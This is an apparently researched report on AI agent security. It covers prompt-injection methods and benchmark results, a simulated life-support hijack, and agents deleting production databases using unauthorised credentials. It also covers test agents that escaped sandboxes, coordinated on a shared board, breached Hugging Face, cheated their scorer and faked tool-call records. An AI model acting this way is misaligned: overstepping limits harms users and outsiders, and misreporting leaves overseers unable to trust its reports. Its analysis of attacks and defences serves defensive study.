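Software projects often contain configuration files that tell a coding agent how to behave or which commands to run. In May 2026, the security company Adversa showed that a malicious project could run an attacker's code after a single click in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI. In about six months, Anthropic issued three patches for attacks through configuration files. In June, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a similar flaw in Amazon Q, which could automatically run commands from a malicious project's configuration once the user agreed to trust the project. A trust prompt gives limited protection when developers have to accept it before they can start work.

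Companies also publish instructions for agents on their websites, often in a plain-text file named llms.txt. Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* describes a scan of more than 6,200 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and major technology vendors. Researchers found 120 suspect references to code packages or other domains in about 8,265 of these files, so at most 1.5% of the files contained one. But an attacker who gains control of one referenced package could reach every agent that follows the file.

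Agents do follow such documentation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers traced installations of untrusted code to agents including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that both agents and the people supervising them accept vendors' documentation as true.

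Attacks hidden in bug reports, which programmers also expect to act on, have the highest success rate in this group. The security company Tenet planted a fake report in Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor followed the instructions in it 85% of the time.

### How often injection succeeds

Attacks by separate researchers are hard to compare, so developers also rely on shared tests. The largest is a public competition that the security company Gray Swan runs with AI developers and the British and American governments. In the round that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and didn't mention it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%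 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But a success rate per attempt understates the threat from a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a commercial agent and plant only the instructions that worked.

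Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, with scenarios that include destroying data, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Models have quickly become better at resisting these attacks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. By autumn, attacks saved from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

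*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. The team built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a simple task, such as booking a tutoring session, and reads planted text meant to make it do something unrelated, such as recording someone's blood pressure. A group of AI agents repeatedly rewrote the planted text, learning from each failure. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attack failed, so higher numbers mean a safer model.

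| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

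Gemini 4 Argon looked secure until a stronger model attacked it. For now, outside attackers may struggle to match the strongest results, because the researchers used Gemini 4 Argon without its usual safety classifiers. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 broke through Gemini 4 Argon's defences in only about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The three lowest-ranked open-weight models had almost no resistance, which matters to any organisation that runs one as an agent on its own servers.

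The planted actions were harmless, so a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous request. Kurakin and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that routine steps can still combine into an attack such as ransomware. The test also left out the filters that normally surround Gemini. In a smaller trial with those filters on, attackers succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had failed in nearly every scenario of the main test. That trial used a weaker attacker, fewer attempts and different scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the filters.

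Even without persistence, attackers can get past a model that does well on standard tests by making planted instructions fit the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models reject planted instructions largely because they look out of place. They compared standard attacks with attacks designed to stay close to the user's task, allowing three attempts each and no adaptation. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, the standard attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 5.9% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks that aimed at a plausible but wrong step succeeded in 7.5% to 32.4%. The success rate rose from 2.3% to 32.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol and from 1.5% to 7.5% against Claude Opus 5.

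Not every wrong step does damage, and the rates on AgentDojo fell to between 2.8% and 12.8% when the target had to be harmful as well as close to the task. Closeness to the task still matters for an agent that is allowed to delete data. During a disk clean-up, an instruction to wipe the whole server would look strange, but a note that adds one more folder to the list of disposable ones would not.

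Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Planted text can also disrupt the user's task. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, the older model GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an injection and 62.6% when the material contained one.

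### Injection in a simulated life-support system

Few of these tests involve a critical system. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat and instructed them to keep four crew members alive. The agents worked in four-hour shifts. From the seventh shift, an attacker added messages to the data they had to read, arguing in instalments that the crew's survival was not their responsibility. The attacker could not falsify readings or operate equipment, and an agent that switched something off could switch it back on.

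In 35 of the 720 episodes that Habdank analysed, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off. The outcome depended mostly on how the system prompt described the channel that carried the message. Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six episodes in which the prompt presented the channel as the agent's assignment, and in none of the six in which it presented the same text as a message from a peer. When the prompt presented the channel as the agent's assignment, GPT-5.6 models shut down life support in 16 of 17 episodes and GPT-6 models in 1 of 33. Claude Sonnet 5 did not shut down life support under any description of the channel.

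The comparison between channels is convincing because the attack text was identical, no agent shut down life support in 38 full-length episodes without an attack, and chance is unlikely to explain six out of six against none. But the result is narrower than the study's title suggests. The operator had told the agent to take its assignment from the trusted channel, so the result shows what can happen after an attacker takes over a trusted source. Text planted on an ordinary web page would be closer to the untrusted channel, where neither Grok model shut anything down, although GPT-5.6 Luna did in 4 of 17 episodes.

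Comparisons between companies deserve much less weight. Habdank selected attacks that had worked, developed them mainly against Grok, and used different ones for different model families. GPT-6 faced attacks designed for its predecessor, and a new attack might succeed more often. Some agents may also have acted differently because they recognised a simulation. In 75% of episodes, Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in its recorded reasoning before the attack began, though this did not stop it from cutting life support. Habdank also reports no sign that the models protected human life more readily than a harmless checking procedure. But the two attacks differed in other ways besides their consequences, so this result is weak evidence about what the models value.

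In 70 of the 90 episodes in which the main attack led to a shutdown, the agent worked out the harmful step for itself and acted before the message had named any equipment.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

The most direct defence is to train the model to give instructions different levels of authority. The operator's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, and then outside material, which may supply facts and guidance but cannot override the other two. Developers generate examples in which planted text conflicts with the task and reward the model for sticking to the task. In a newer method called GPT-Red, an attacking model and a defending model train against each other, so the defender keeps facing new attacks.

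The user loses little from this training, because the agent keeps all its tools and can still change its plan as it learns more. However, a model with too much of it might ignore legitimate advice in a project's documentation. The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in Habdank's simulation and the gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon suggest that developers are making progress, although neither comparison isolates the effect of this training.

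Training makes an agent less likely to obey planted text, however, without guaranteeing that it won't, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Training may also work best on attacks that resemble the training examples. Meta trained Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model, specifically to resist injection. In Gong and colleagues' tests on document tasks, 3.2% of standard attacks on it succeeded, compared with 36.7% of attacks designed to produce a plausible wrong answer. Ranking by source can even help an attacker who gets into a highly ranked source, as in the Amazon Q case.

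### Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A filter, like a misuse classifier, works outside the agent's model. It can scan material before the model reads it and remove anything that looks like an injection, or it can check each proposed action and block those that look dangerous. A filter will catch many crude or reused attacks.

A filter offers no guarantee, because it has to make the same kind of judgement as the model it protects. Kurakin and colleagues report that in 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences of various kinds. Attacks had succeeded almost 0% of the time against these defences, but more than 90% of the time once the attacker could adapt. Friendly Fire got past the classifiers that approve commands in both Claude Code and Codex. The early messages in Habdank's attack contained no requests to switch off equipment, so a filter looking for such requests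 would not have flagged them.

As with misuse classifiers, stricter filters block more legitimate work, especially for security agents. Doubtful actions can also go to a person for approval. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) explains that AWS began requiring users to confirm certain commands after researchers found that Amazon Q could run them from a malicious file without asking. But frequent confirmations remove much of an agent's benefit, and people who see dozens a day tend to stop reading them.

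### Designs in which untrusted text cannot choose actions

Another group of defences limits what a model can do if it is fooled. Gong and colleagues describe one such system, CaMeL, which separates the control of the agent's actions from the untrusted data it handles and restricts where that data can go. Suppose the shop's manager asks for a summary of this week's complaints by email. A system of this kind could handle the request as follows.

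1. A planning model sees only the operator's instructions and the manager's request. It writes a fixed plan: fetch this week's reviews, extract the complaints, and email a summary to the manager.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and returns the complaints as data.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of which values came from the reviews and applies rules about their use, for example that a review may never supply an email address.

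A review containing an instruction to delete the backups now has no effect on the backups. The instruction may fool the second model, but that model cannot call a tool, and the planning model never sees the review. If the software and its rules are correct, planted text cannot add a step to the plan, a guarantee that neither training nor filtering can provide. Rewording the attack, however many times, does not help because no model that controls the actions reads it.

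The promise covers the choice of actions but not the accuracy of the data. An attacker could still get a false complaint into the summary. The danger is greater when the data determines what an action affects. If the plan is to delete whichever folders a notes file marks as obsolete, anyone who can edit that file can choose what the agent deletes. The attacks that Gong and colleagues designed to stay close to the user's task might therefore still work in some form. A plan that includes running a downloaded project's own tests will also run any malware inside them, so the agent would still need a sandbox to guard against Friendly Fire.

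This protection reduces the agent's usefulness the most. An agent investigating a fault has to decide what to do next based on the error messages it reads, and a plan written in advance cannot cover every message. The designer can let the planner see some of the untrusted text, which weakens the guarantee, or have the agent stop and ask a person. Someone also has to write the rules about where data may go and update them as the work changes. The approach suits repetitive tasks, such as processing invoices, much better than open-ended repair work.

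There is still little evidence comparing these defences. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which the literature linked a specific safeguard to a specific attack, but only 278 in which anyone had directly tested the safeguard against the attack. Even in those 278, strong protection was uncommon. For a critical system, Habdank recommends deciding outside the model which channels may change a vital duty, and never letting retrieved text change a duty if violating it would be irreversible. In the simulated habitat, a fixed rule against cutting power to life support would have kept the equipment running even if the agent had accepted the whole message.

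## When an ordinary request ends in deleted data

An agent can also destroy data when its user asks for something harmless and nobody has planted any instructions. In April 2026 this happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its cloud provider, Railway, published accounts of what went wrong.

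### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes the following sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
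3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. According to its own later explanation, it guessed that this would affect only staging. The volume actually held the live database.
4. To delete the volume, the agent needed a credential for Railway. It found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not realise that it also allowed the holder to delete storage.
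5. The agent sent Railway a single request. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups disappeared with it. This took nine seconds.

The agent went well outside its scope when it used the token. But it made a single destructive call, and no further damage has been reported, so this was not runaway behaviour.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote in his post on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, a day after Railway advertised a new service for AI agents on 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives 25 April, the date of Crane's post.

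On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

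PocketOS got its data back, as Crane announced in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He adds that the agent's request went through an older part of Railway's system, which made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about three days, long enough to disrupt businesses that had never used the agent.

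### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent on the coding platform Replit when the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune reported that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he managed to recover it anyway.

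The third case involved DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The deletion took place on 26 February 2026 and became public in March. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by DataTalks.Club's founder, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how he was using Claude Code to help move another website to AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a record of the ones it controls. Claude Code advised him to keep the website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

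Grigorev had recently changed computers and left Terraform's record on the old one, so Terraform treated his existing servers as missing and started building new ones. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old files to the new computer, and the agent replaced the current record with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would have Terraform remove everything on the record, because this would be cleaner than deleting items individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' work, and all the backups he could see.

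| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wanted | To try building software with an agent | To remove duplicate servers | To complete a task in staging |
| What should have prevented the deletion | A code freeze | An instruction to delete only the duplicates | Written rules against destructive actions |
| How the data came back | Lemkin recovered it | AWS found a hidden backup and restored it after 24 hours | Railway recovered it after about three days |

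In all three cases, the agent could reach live data while doing work that did not require changing it. The user's instructions separated the task from the live data, but the agent's permissions did not. Techzine argues in its coverage of PocketOS that rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls. One mistaken action was enough to delete the data, and in two of the cases it also removed the backups the customer was relying on. A credential with narrower permissions or a delay before permanent deletion could have limited the damage.

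All three users were also lucky. Grigorev paid for a more expensive AWS support plan to get help quickly, and while he waited he had to consider that the data might be permanently lost.

### What 547 reported failures can tell us

Three well-publicised accidents give little idea of what usually goes wrong. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected a larger sample from GitHub, a website where developers share code and users report problems with it. They began with 16,586 reports from the pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They used votes from three language models to pick out reports of safety failures, which left 789. Al Hasan and two other reviewers then read these and confirmed 547. They excluded installation errors, feature requests and bugs that had caused no operational harm.

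The reviewers rated 176 of the failures high and 150 critical. A high rating meant serious damage that took a lot of manual work to repair, and a critical rating meant immediate, irreversible harm. The ratings describe harm to the user, usually a developer, so a critical rating does not mean that the agent was working in a critical environment. One critical case was a $2,400 bill that built up over six months because an agent had chosen an expensive database for 35 megabytes of data.

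Many failures caused more than one kind of harm. The reviewers found damage to a working system in 411 cases, lost data in 170, a security breach in 101 and financial loss in 48. In the most common type of failure, with 221 cases, the agent broke an explicit instruction from the user. Another 134 cases involved destructive operations. In one of them, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session.

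This sample can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because it contains only failures. If users had given the agents 10,000 tasks, 547 failures would be a rate of 5.5%. With 10 million tasks, the rate would be about 0.005%. Nobody knows the real number of tasks, and the count of failures is incomplete because many users never file a report and companies often deal with such problems privately.

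The proportion of severe cases is also hard to interpret. Developers are much more likely to report a deleted database than a badly named file, so the 60% figure may greatly overstate how often failures are serious. Fixing bugs and setting up systems account for over 65% of the cases, but developers may use agents more for these tasks than for others. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot compare the risks of different tasks, yet they also write that letting an agent change code "significantly increases the likelihood" of a breakdown. This is very plausible, since an agent that can only read files cannot delete them, but a collection that contains only failures cannot establish it.

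The study is more useful as a list of what can go wrong, and it suggests that PocketOS was not a freak event. Its monthly figures cover June 2025 to January 2026, so it includes few of the models that people use now.

### Counting reports on social media

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, looks for similar incidents on the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its first count, which covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The researchers collected 3.39 million posts that mentioned AI alongside signs of a problem and included an image or a link to a conversation. A language model reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept the 895 that scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

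The Centre defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. But its count covers "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes openly exceeding instructions. The sample includes the DataTalks.Club case, even though the agent had announced what it was about to do. Other cases involve no deletion, such as one in which an agent invented test results. Bordoloi, writing for the technology site Sify, complains that the Centre relies more on its language than on its data. The word "scheming" does suggest something more sinister than most of these cases.

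The evidence for individual incidents is often weak. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more. The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts and found that Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other. This supports the scores, but neither a model nor a person can reliably tell from a screenshot whether someone has doctored it or left out what came before.

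Most of the harms were limited or easy to reverse, but Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs, after the user asked it to clear a cache. In another case, an agent kept deleting or archiving emails after its user repeatedly told it to stop. If the report is accurate, that was runaway behaviour, unlike the deletion at PocketOS.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably does not explain the whole increase. But far more people may have been using agents by March, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that users may also have become better at documenting what they saw. Without usage figures, nobody can tell whether a given agent had become more likely to misbehave.

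The same caution applies to the Centre's later figures. In August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that incidents had almost doubled in a month. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the numbers as 158 in June, 306 in July and 1,664 recorded so far in 2026. But the Centre had already found 319 in the 32 days up to 12 March, so unless it changed its method in between, July was a return to the earlier level after a quiet June.

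METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a stricter definition than the Centre. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR selects and scores these cases individually. Its total and the Centre's 1,664 measure different things, and neither is an estimate of how many incidents have occurred.

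### Why a "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presented this as an admission "on the record", and many headlines called it a confession.

The model produced the reply as it produces any other output, from the text it received. That text was the session so far, probably including its instructions and earlier tool calls, followed by a question that implied it had done something wrong. The session text is good evidence of the rules and the agent's tool calls, so the model could report both accurately. The text may not contain the reason for the deletion, but the model can still produce a plausible one. An apology is also a likely response to an upset user. Live Science notes that earlier research found AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend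 to give users the answer they seem to want.

The Replit agent, for example, told Lemkin that it had panicked, which is how a person might explain such a mistake. It also wrongly said that he could not recover the data. If he had believed it, he might not have tried to restore the database. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that blamed a crash on changes that had never happened, and another that justified skipping a step by claiming an ability it did not have.

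Yet Al Hasan and Biswas themselves quote agents' admissions when they discuss the causes of failures. In one, an agent wrote that it had tried to blame the user instead of admitting its mistake. That explanation may be correct, but the agent had just given a false one.

Step 3 is the uncertain part of the PocketOS case. Railway confirms the token, the request and the deletion, but the claim that the agent guessed comes from the agent itself. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of some details for this reason. Investigators can still use the agent's explanation to decide what to check, such as whether staging and the live system shared a volume. Records from before the deletion, including any reasoning the model wrote at the time, would be better evidence of why it acted, and experiments that change one feature of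 the situation at a time would be better still.

Accepting the agent's confession that it guessed could also lead to the wrong fix, which is to tell it never to guess. Its instructions apparently already included such a rule, which it quoted in capital letters in its reply.

### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while many readers blamed Crane. The dispute matters in practice because whoever is responsible for such a loss has the strongest reason to prevent another.

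The model, and so Anthropic, can be blamed because the model decided to delete the data. Nobody had asked for a deletion, the written rules prohibited destructive actions without a request, and the agent used a credential it had not been given for the task. A careful engineer would have stopped and asked. Crane also points out that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so the company could not answer that he should have bought a better one. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 of the failures in their study and attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the software around it. That sample is too small to show which causes most such failures, and even a better model will make some mistakes.

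The harness, rather than the model, sent the request to Railway, and Cursor's maker controlled the harness. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop an agent from damaging a live system. According to Crane, a Cursor employee had also acknowledged a serious bug in December 2025, after an agent ran commands despite being told to run nothing. A company that sells such protection should expect customers to rely on it. In Cursor's defence, a harness would have to recognise which of countless possible requests to outside services are destructive. When Railway announced the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

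Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website could undo the deletion for 48 hours, but the same deletion through its API, the channel that programs use, took effect at once, even though Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents to its platform. Railway extended the delay to the API within days, so the protection was feasible.

Crane also complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens limit where the holder can act more than what the holder can do. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have let its holder delete the live database.

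The case against Railway is the strongest of the four because the missing delay would have made everyone else's mistakes reversible. In Railway's defense, the request carried a valid credential, its customers' automated systems depend on the API carrying out their requests, and it kept the copies that saved PocketOS.

The user decides what an agent can access. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and its newest independent backup was three months old. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to live code. Crane answered such criticism with "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. He was right that PocketOS had not authorised the agent to use that token, but the agent could still use anything PocketOS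 left where it could read it.

There is more reason to blame the user in the DataTalks.Club case. Grigorev rejected the agent's advice to keep the projects separate, gave it the old record and let it proceed after it had announced what it would do. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on his new laptop. "This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote, and he took responsibility again in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. But AWS's deletion protection was switched off, and he realized too late that deleting the database would also delete his backups.

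Responsibility was easier to assign in the Replit case, because Replit supplied both the agent and the platform. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

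## Security agents that attacked real organisations during tests in 2026

The agents at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club destroyed their own users' data. In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that agents taking security tests had attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July, Anthropic disclosed three more on 30 July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed another on 4 August, and Meta followed on 5 August.

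The tests measured how well models can hack, so every agent had instructions to break into something. The intended targets were simulated companies or programs set up for the tests, and nobody asked an agent to attack a real organisation. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had also switched off the misuse classifiers that screen the public versions of these models. The cases therefore show what such agents can do to a real organisation, but not how often a criminal who asked for an attack would get one, because the criminal would choose the target and, on a commercial service, would first have to get past the classifiers.

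The agents also reached the internet in different ways. Breaking out of isolation means getting past a barrier, whereas an agent connected by accident may have no indication that it was meant to be isolated.

| Who ran the test | Models involved | How the agents got online | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | They broke out of isolation | Hugging Face, and customers of two other services |
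| Anthropic, with Irregular | Four Claude models | Someone left a connection open by mistake | One organisation in each of four incidents, plus other systems that ran a malicious package |
| Meta, with Irregular | Muse Spark 1.1 | Someone left a connection open by mistake | One organisation |
| AISI | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The testers gave them access | An open-source project and several people |

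### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to write an exploit that retrieves a hidden flag. The agent is supposed to use only that flaw. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviews it uses with its commercial models. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes shared one service, an internal server from which agents could install software packages. That server had internet access so that it could fetch the packages.

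Agents had been misusing the package server since May, during training. On 8 May an agent whose spreadsheet task depended on online files tried and failed to reach the internet through the server. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which gave agents that were meant to work alone a shared message board. By 26 May some had reached the internet. Others, which had limited web access, used six Hugging Face credentials already exposed online to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the later break-in.

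In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the package server. On 4 July, the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within two days, agents had set up a new board and exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet again.

The agents then took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for a similar test, and used it as a base. Modal said that the customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet, and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

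On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined these credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to read secrets from its servers and then run their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker, a machine that processes datasets, to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform.

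Most of the damage was to confidentiality, as agents copied private data, some of which ended up on public Hugging Face pages. One agent opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody merged it. OpenAI does not describe the agents deleting any of Hugging Face's data, although agents with this much control could probably have interrupted the service. Hugging Face had to investigate a large intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

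The agents also attacked OpenAI. One replaced a trusted software image on the package server with a doctored version, though OpenAI found no sign that any other system had run it. On 19 July agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Some of the agents active that day were running a different unreleased model, and these agents got back into the package server with keys and code that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

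This was runaway behaviour on a large scale: the agents went outside their scope and moved from one company's systems to another's, and most did not stop by choice. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for unclear reasons, and Hugging Face had to cut off the rest.

The unreleased model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, but it matters more to other organisations because the public can use it. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face worker, then tried to reach a wider set of secrets, but Hugging Face's access rules blocked it. Another Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

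OpenAI concludes that agents can now successfully attack "hardened production environments", but Hugging Face is better described as a well-run company with some gaps, which probably makes it typical. Finding several previously unknown flaws was a considerable feat, but the agents started with credentials that anyone could have found online. In Irregular's tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra had no recorded success against a fully hardened target.

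### What outside investigators found

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

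OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack was starting, over 90% took part. We cannot infer how a typical agent would behave from that figure, because the agents that found the board were usually stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for a way to cheat.

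The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. They developed rules for asking one another to wait and for vetoing risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written their messages. Much of this worked badly. For example, one agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Even so, Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents ran experiments for the others even though this was likely to ruin their own tasks.

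The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without writing an exploit, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there showing how the scoring worked. For agents that already had the flags, this is a better explanation than a search for answers to steal, which OpenAI's technical report emphasises more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag. It adds that OpenAI's scorer never checked how flags were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

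The agents knew that Hugging Face was real. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

Some agents also falsified their own records. An agent's tool calls are normally better evidence than its later explanation, as the PocketOS case showed, but about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. These showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler tampering.

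The review has other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI also agreed on the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential information. The investigators could not question the main model. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running that model had joined the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied. The sequence of events is much more certain than any one agent's motives, because Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed the events from their own records.

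The Hugging Face break-in seems unlikely to have been staged to advertise a powerful new model, although Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts of this kind. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible, and the disclosure exposed serious weaknesses in OpenAI's own security.

### Anthropic's tests and an open connection

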